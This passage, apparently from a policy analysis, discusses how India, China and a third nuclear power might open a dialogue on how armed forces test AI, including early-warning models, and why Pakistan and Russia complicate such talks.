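A dialogue among the three states would need a new setting. The NPT and the group of five nuclear-weapon states exclude India. The Conference on Disarmament includes all three, but it works by consensus and has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. China has long avoided nuclear talks that might imply it accepts India as a nuclear-weapon state, while India told the First Committee that its status was not "for others to grant". Talks about how armed forces test AI would not have to settle that dispute. Researchers and retired officers could begin with the kind of equipment comparisons Saalman recommends, and officials could join later.

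Such a dialogue would leave out Pakistan and Russia. India would be unlikely to accept limits that did not apply to Pakistan, and Pakistan wants any discussion to cover AI in conventional forces as well. The three-way talks would therefore be better suited to technical questions, such as how to test a warning model on events that were not in its training data. Notifications and crisis contacts are more practical between pairs of rivals, who would have only minutes to interpret a missile launch by the other side.
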